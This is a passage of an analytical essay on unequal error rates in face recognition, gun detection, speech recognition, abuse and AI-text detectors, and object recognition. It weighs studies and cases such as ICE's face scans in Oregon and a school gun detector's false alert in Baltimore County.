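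Footage of another scan in Oregon shows agents holding a phone up to a farm worker they have already restrained. One agent then says that Mobile Fortify "couldn't find him", according to Truthout's *Newly released footage highlights ICE's use of facial recognition technology*. The agents had chosen the location partly by using Elite, a separate map-based app described in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In both cases agents detained the person before the scan, so a more accurate face scanner could not have prevented the detention, though it might have ended it sooner.

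In February 2026, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred immigration agents in Oregon from arresting people without a warrant unless they were likely to escape (Michigan Public's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026)). Public Citizen, which is helping represent the people who sued, says ICE has appealed. The order restricts arrests, but agents can still scan faces.

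These cases show that the app makes errors, but not how often or whether it errs more on any racial group. Gurmu and colleagues argue that it does err more on some groups, and cite *Gender Shades*, which tested programs that guess a person's sex. Their stronger argument is that residents who look or sound foreign to an agent are likely to be scanned more often, and each scan is another chance of a false match. In Minnesota, agents scanned people in places where they assumed immigrants would be, before knowing their immigration status, and so scanned citizens too.

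Searching a very large database increases that chance. The app that ICE plans to give local police would search hundreds of millions of images. By NIST's formula, even with a false match rate of one in a billion, about 18% of searches for people who are not in a gallery of 200 million would return a false positive. An earlier app for local officers, Mobile Identify, displayed an instruction after each scan either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Officers who see only such an instruction, and not the matched photo, cannot check whether the match is correct.

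### Arrests in cities with and without face recognition

In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared 1,136 American cities in 2016 to find out whether face recognition makes arrests more unequal overall. They found higher Black arrest rates and lower white arrest rates where police used the technology, mainly among adults, and concluded that it contributes to racial disparity.

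Cities that use face recognition differ from cities that don't. To make the two groups comparable, the researchers estimated how likely each city's police were to use it, based on the city's recorded characteristics. Their "doubly robust" method adds a second model, which predicts arrests, and gives a sound estimate if either model is correct. But both models can account only for measured differences. An aggressive police department, for example, might buy more surveillance technology and also arrest more Black people. The data also cover only one year, so they cannot show whether the racial gap existed before the technology.

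The lower white arrest rates are a reason for doubt, because false matches could add arrests of Black people but would not obviously prevent arrests of white people. Police might have shifted their attention from white suspects to Black ones, but an unmeasured difference between the cities seems at least as likely.

A later study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 reached a more favourable conclusion. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) reports that adopting face recognition was followed by less serious violence and fewer homicides, with no increase in racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in cities that adopted the technology with changes in cities that did not. If the gap between Black and white arrest rates grew by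 30 per 100,000 people in both groups, the estimated effect on the gap would be zero, even if the adopting cities had a wider gap from the start.

This is a better design than a comparison within a single year, but it assumes that the two sets of cities would otherwise have changed in the same way. The study's tests supported that assumption. But police may have adopted face recognition alongside other measures that reduced violence, such as more cameras or new homicide units. This kind of regression can also mislead if an effect grows over time, because cities that adopted early may serve as the comparison for cities that adopted late. The study found larger reductions in violence among early adopters. It interprets this as a sign that benefits accumulate, but the result is slightly odd, since the earliest software was the least accurate.

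The two studies reach conflicting conclusions, but both could be right if face recognition widened the racial gap mainly in arrests for theft or minor offences, since the first covered arrests in general and the second covered arrests for violence. Neither measured false matches. Police make millions of arrests a year nationwide, so the 16 known wrongful arrests are too few to affect arrest rates. Any effect visible in city arrest rates must therefore come mostly from how police use the technology on people it identifies correctly.

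Both designs also depend on knowing which departments used face recognition, and departments are not always open about it. According to *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on bans in Massachusetts, Boston said when it banned the technology that it had never used it, but documents obtained by the ACLU recorded numerous uses by its detectives. If researchers put such cities in the wrong group at random, the estimated effect will usually be too small, which might help explain a finding of no racial disparity. If secretive departments also police differently, the estimate could be too large or too small.

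Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson, who co-wrote the 2022 study, have since become more positive about the technology. Their team had written in Scientific American that there was no solid evidence that it improved crime control. In a later opinion piece, excerpted on beSpacific, the Johnsons write that it "saves lives" when police use it responsibly. The study of violent crime gives that claim some support but does not settle it. In both articles they attribute much of the danger to how police use the software, and in the earlier one they warned that even software without errors could make policing less equal.

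### Accurate software and biased selection

Victoria Burton-Harris, a lawyer for Robert Williams, warns that facial recognition is "dangerous when wrong, and it is dangerous when right" (Burton-Harris). An accurate scanner lets police identify more people at less cost, including people they had no good reason to stop. If police look for wanted people mainly in Black neighbourhoods, they will arrest more of the wanted people there, while equally wanted people elsewhere stay free. Arrests would be unequal even if every match were correct. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about live cameras, whose locations can burden marginalised communities even if the software has no bias.

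The best reply is that police have to identify suspects somehow, and the alternatives to face recognition may be worse. In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option*, the law professor Jane Bambauer asks of each objection, "Compared to what?" She cites error rates of 20% or more for eyewitnesses at line-ups and under 10% for face recognition in the field. She also argues that a search starting from a picture of the crime leaves police less freedom to choose a suspect. An officer acting on a hunch can pursue a poor man and ignore a rich one, but would find that harder to do if the search had matched the rich man.

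Bambauer's comparison of error rates is weaker than it looks, because the rates measure different tasks and the software's rate depends on the size of the gallery. In many of the American cases, the search chose the person whose photo the eyewitness then saw, so it did not replace the eyewitness. Bambauer expects that the software's racial gap may already be smaller than the gap in human identifications, but she gives no measurements. The other-race effect in memory experiments is much smaller than the gaps of tenfold or more in some algorithms. The software may still make fewer errors in total than people, and setting its threshold separately for each group, as she suggests, could equalise the false match rates.

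The argument about police discretion is stronger, but it depends on whose photos are in the gallery. A search of arrest photos cannot find the rich man if police have never arrested him. To give him the same chance of being found as anyone else, police would need a gallery that includes nearly everybody, which many people who object to racial profiling would also oppose.

Bambauer also argues that a cheap tool would reduce profiling, because police who can search for every suspect and scan every district have no excuse for concentrating on minority areas. This may hold for searches of crime footage, which take little of an officer's time, but it is less convincing for street scans, where an officer must still respond to each match. South Wales officers had a cheap app and used it only about five times a week, so cost probably didn't determine whom they scanned.

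She limits her defence to searches that start from a crime or a warrant, and says in a note that the benefits do not apply to mass surveillance or to investigations that start from a suspect. Her defence does not cover the Oregon scans, because agents had already picked the people they scanned with the phone.

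## The same failure in weapon detection, speech, text and object recognition

Schools, hospitals and websites use other classifiers to detect guns in camera footage, turn speech into text, flag writing as abusive or machine-written, and name the objects in a photo. These classifiers also make more mistakes on inputs that their training examples covered poorly, though some of their mistakes have other causes.

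### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera footage for objects resembling guns, flagged something in his hand. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the snack bag. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents Allen and three Black friends, says on its page *Omnilert* that officers handcuffed and searched all four.

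The state's inspector general for education found that the bag alone had not set off the alert. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that the software reacted to a combination of Allen's hand movements, the object's position and its reflective surface. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present.

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

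- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert. Its own monitoring staff had reviewed the images and passed them on.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal, who had seen the alert but not the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

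The company's reviewers missed the error, but the second review caught it within two minutes. Officials here rejected the false alert and the principal then acted on a copy of it, whereas in the wrongful arrests after face recognition searches, police accepted a false match. Fifteen people had received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner, and the principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. Officers heard about the alert as a report of an armed person, which sounds like something a witness saw.

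Omnilert's monitoring discarded 96% of the objects that its software first flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives, which is a slight overstatement because some showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. If many of these alerts had scores near 90%, the scores were far higher than the danger warranted. But guns are so rare in schools that even very accurate software would raise mostly false alerts.

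Weapon detectors can also miss real guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

The inspector general also examined complaints that the software targets students of colour and found no evidence of bias, WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports. According to the Baltimore Banner, the office reasoned that the software analyses moving objects and does not take race or gender into account. This is a weak argument, because face matchers don't take race as an input either, yet they misidentify people in some groups more often. A gun detector might, for example, make more mistakes when a dark object is hard to distinguish from a dark hand. Testers could check this by filming people with different skin tones making the same gestures with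 the same objects. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which concerns the principal's decision rather than the software.

The case shows that the system can fail on an unusual view of an ordinary object. One false alert is not enough to tell whether the system fails more often on Black students, and the inspector general's finding did not include error rates by race.

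The students sued the company, the county and individual officials on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their allegation that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They want a court to bar the system until the schools have adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. Their lawyers also recommend sending cancellations automatically to the police dispatch system. This might have stopped the officers before they reached Allen.

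### Speech recognition

Researchers have measured racial gaps in speech recognition much more thoroughly. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software gets wrong, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it adds, and N is the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "They walking too fast" and the software writes "They're walking to fast", two of the four words are wrong and the error rate is 50%.

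In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026) recount in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases. The systems therefore had trouble mainly with pronunciation, and less with word choice.

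*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available speech recognition models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts. With all nine, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That gap is smaller than in the 2020 study (5.7 percentage points instead of 16), but the ratio between the two rates is larger (3 instead of 1.8). Read prompts are easier to transcribe than interviews, so comparing the two studies gives only a rough idea of progress.

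For one model, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the difference between the error rates for Black speakers (10.3%) and white speakers (9.4%) was small enough to be due to chance. Ginjala and colleagues count this as a real narrowing of the gap, but the two rates were close because the model did poorly on both groups. They also report that its highest error rate for any ethnic group was 3.1 times its lowest, which puts the lowest at about 3.3%.

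More varied training data seems to help everyone, though not equally. Wav2Vec2-large, which its developers fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks, had an error rate of 41.6% for Black speakers. The Whisper models learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of more varied recordings, and Whisper-large-v3's error rate for Black speakers was a quarter of that. Its error rate for the best-served group fell further, to about an eighth of Wav2Vec2-large's, so the ratio between the two groups' error rates doubled. The models also differ in design, so the data cannot explain all of the improvement.

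Mojarad and Tang tested how two features of African American English affect errors in five speech recognition systems, using 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. The features were the dropped consonant in "tes'" for "test" and the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "She happy". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more, while the dropped consonant mostly caused errors in the word it belonged to. When both occurred together, their effects added up without clearly making each other worse. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The sample included no white speakers, so the study does not measure a racial gap.

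Accents from outside the United States cause similar trouble. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for English spoken by Vietnamese speakers. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. On one accent, a model from Meta had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than the model released before it.

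Choosing the accent with the worst results in each set overstates the gaps a typical speaker would experience, and some developers were trying to cover more languages, not to improve English. Still, the developers had little chance of noticing the problem, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports took any account of accents.

Speech recognition models can add words nobody said when they transcribe unfamiliar speech, which is worse than getting a word wrong. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, these additions gave Whisper-large-v3 a higher error rate than the smallest Whisper model in the test, 19.0% against 17.6%. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". Ginjala and colleagues also inserted silence into recordings, which made Whisper-small's error rate about four times as high on African accents but hardly changed it on Canadian accents.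 A test on clean recordings would have missed most of the gap between the two groups.

A nurse who relies on a faulty transcript of a patient's visit could miss a symptom. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home-care visits, *Decoding disparities*, in which Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The study found that the service did especially badly on short utterances, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker. The researchers compared transcripts and did not follow the patients' care, so the study does not show whether the errors affected it.

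The effect on users is better documented. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Some changed how they spoke so that the software would recognize their words.

### African American English labelled as abusive

Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that a classifier can learn to misjudge a dialect from the people who label its training examples. In the collections of tweets they studied, human raters had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if its author was African American. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

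Adding more tweets in African American English to the training data would not solve this problem if raters labelled them the same way, as in the earlier hiring example. Better instructions for raters might help. The harm would come from a website removing a harmless post, but the study tested classifiers on collected tweets and did not count removals.

Classifiers that select training text can cause underrepresentation. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Deas and colleagues, which found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. Common quality filters, which are meant to discard badly written pages, removed it more often than mainstream American English, so the filtered text used to train models contains even less of the dialect. This newer evidence suggests that text classifiers treat the dialect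 unfairly, but it doesn't show whether today's abuse filters still have the gap that Sap and colleagues measured.

### Non-native English labelled as machine-written

Some programs that look for AI-written text rely on how predictable the words are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the average surprise of a text is

H = −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

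Perplexity, the more common measure, is e^H. If every word in a text had a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity would be 10. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with small vocabularies.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested this by running seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (Liang, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays, which came from a Chinese educational forum. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, which had unusually low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) gives the average for the American essays as 5.1%. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the age of their writers,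 so language may not explain the whole gap.

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found the reverse. Average surprise was higher for non-native writers (3.48) than for native schoolchildren (3.19), whereas in the English essays it was lower for non-native writers (2.50 against 2.99). They argue that a small vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less predictable, and that mistakes matter more in Czech because it has many more word endings to get wrong.

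None of the three kinds of detector they tested was systematically biased against non-native writers. The simplest, trained mainly on news and magazines, wrongly flagged 8.7% of non-native essays and 6.2% of native ones as AI-written, a difference that chance could explain. It also flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so its errors depended much more on whether the kind of text was unfamiliar than on whether the writer was a native speaker.

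Results for English vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers and measured false positives on those written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags everything is useless, so the detectors near 100% were probably using thresholds that don't suit academic writing.

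Park and colleagues also tested versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had edited. After editing, the share falsely flagged by a detector called MAGE fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, as would be expected if detectors simply penalised non-native style. But the share falsely flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

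Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, did better on real applications. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that they rarely labelled admissions essays "AI" if applicants had submitted them before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted low-confidence results. A university's choice of setting can therefore matter as much as its choice of product. The reported rates do not separate native from non-native applicants, so the two groups' rates could still differ even when the overall rate is low.

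Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, says it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). False flags could lead to accusations of cheating, but the studies that measured their rates tested essays and did not follow what happened to students. Non-native writers are not a racial group, but a gap that affects Chinese students may have much the same effect as one based on national origin.

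### Household objects from poorer countries

In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested commercial object recognition systems on photos of household goods from homes around the world. The systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate for households earning under $50 a month than for those earning over $3,500, and 15 to 20 points less accurate on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on items from the United States.

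Soap may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another, and a classifier trained mostly on pictures of bottles will not recognise the bar. An unfamiliar setting can also cause errors, such as when a toothbrush is not in a bathroom. Training on more photos from poorer homes should help with both problems.

The systems DeVries and colleagues tested in 2019 are now seven years old, so their results are a poor guide to how current systems perform. Current systems may still rely on familiar settings, since the larger models that Sarridis and colleagues tested in 2026 still relied on misleading cues. The 2026 tests did not compare countries, and nobody in the 2019 study lost money or was refused a service because of a recognition error.

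### Comparing the classifiers

| Classifier | Input it handled badly | Measured gap | Likely cause | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun detector | Snack bag held at an angle | None published by race | Unusual view of an object | Police handcuffed students |
| Speech recognition | Speech of Black Americans | 8.5% against 2.8% of words (2026) | Pronunciation the system learned poorly | Users felt excluded |
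| Abuse filter | Tweets in African American English | Up to twice as many flags (2019) | Unfair labels | None in the study |
| AI-text detector | Chinese students' English essays | 61% against 5% (2023) | Predictable wording as a cue | None in the study |
| Object recognition | Household goods in poorer countries | 15 to 20 points (2019) | Unfamiliar objects and settings | None in the study |

Speech and object recognition are most like face recognition, because their classifiers have to learn details that vary within a group that is underrepresented in the training data. More varied examples should reduce these errors, although the speech results show that accuracy may improve even faster for the group the system already recognizes best. Abuse filters need fairer labels, and AI-text detectors need a better cue than how predictable the words are. In Baltimore County, a better-trained detector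 might not have raised the false alert, but a reliable way to withdraw the alert would have prevented the armed response even with the same software.

The size of a measured racial gap does not reliably indicate how much harm has come to light. The gun detector has no published error rate by race, yet four students had guns pointed at them after its false alert. Speech recognition has one of the best-measured racial gaps, but researchers have not traced a wrong medical decision to it. This may be partly because some errors are easier to notice. Students whom police handcuff know something has gone wrong and can sue, while a patient whose words the software garbled may never see the transcript.
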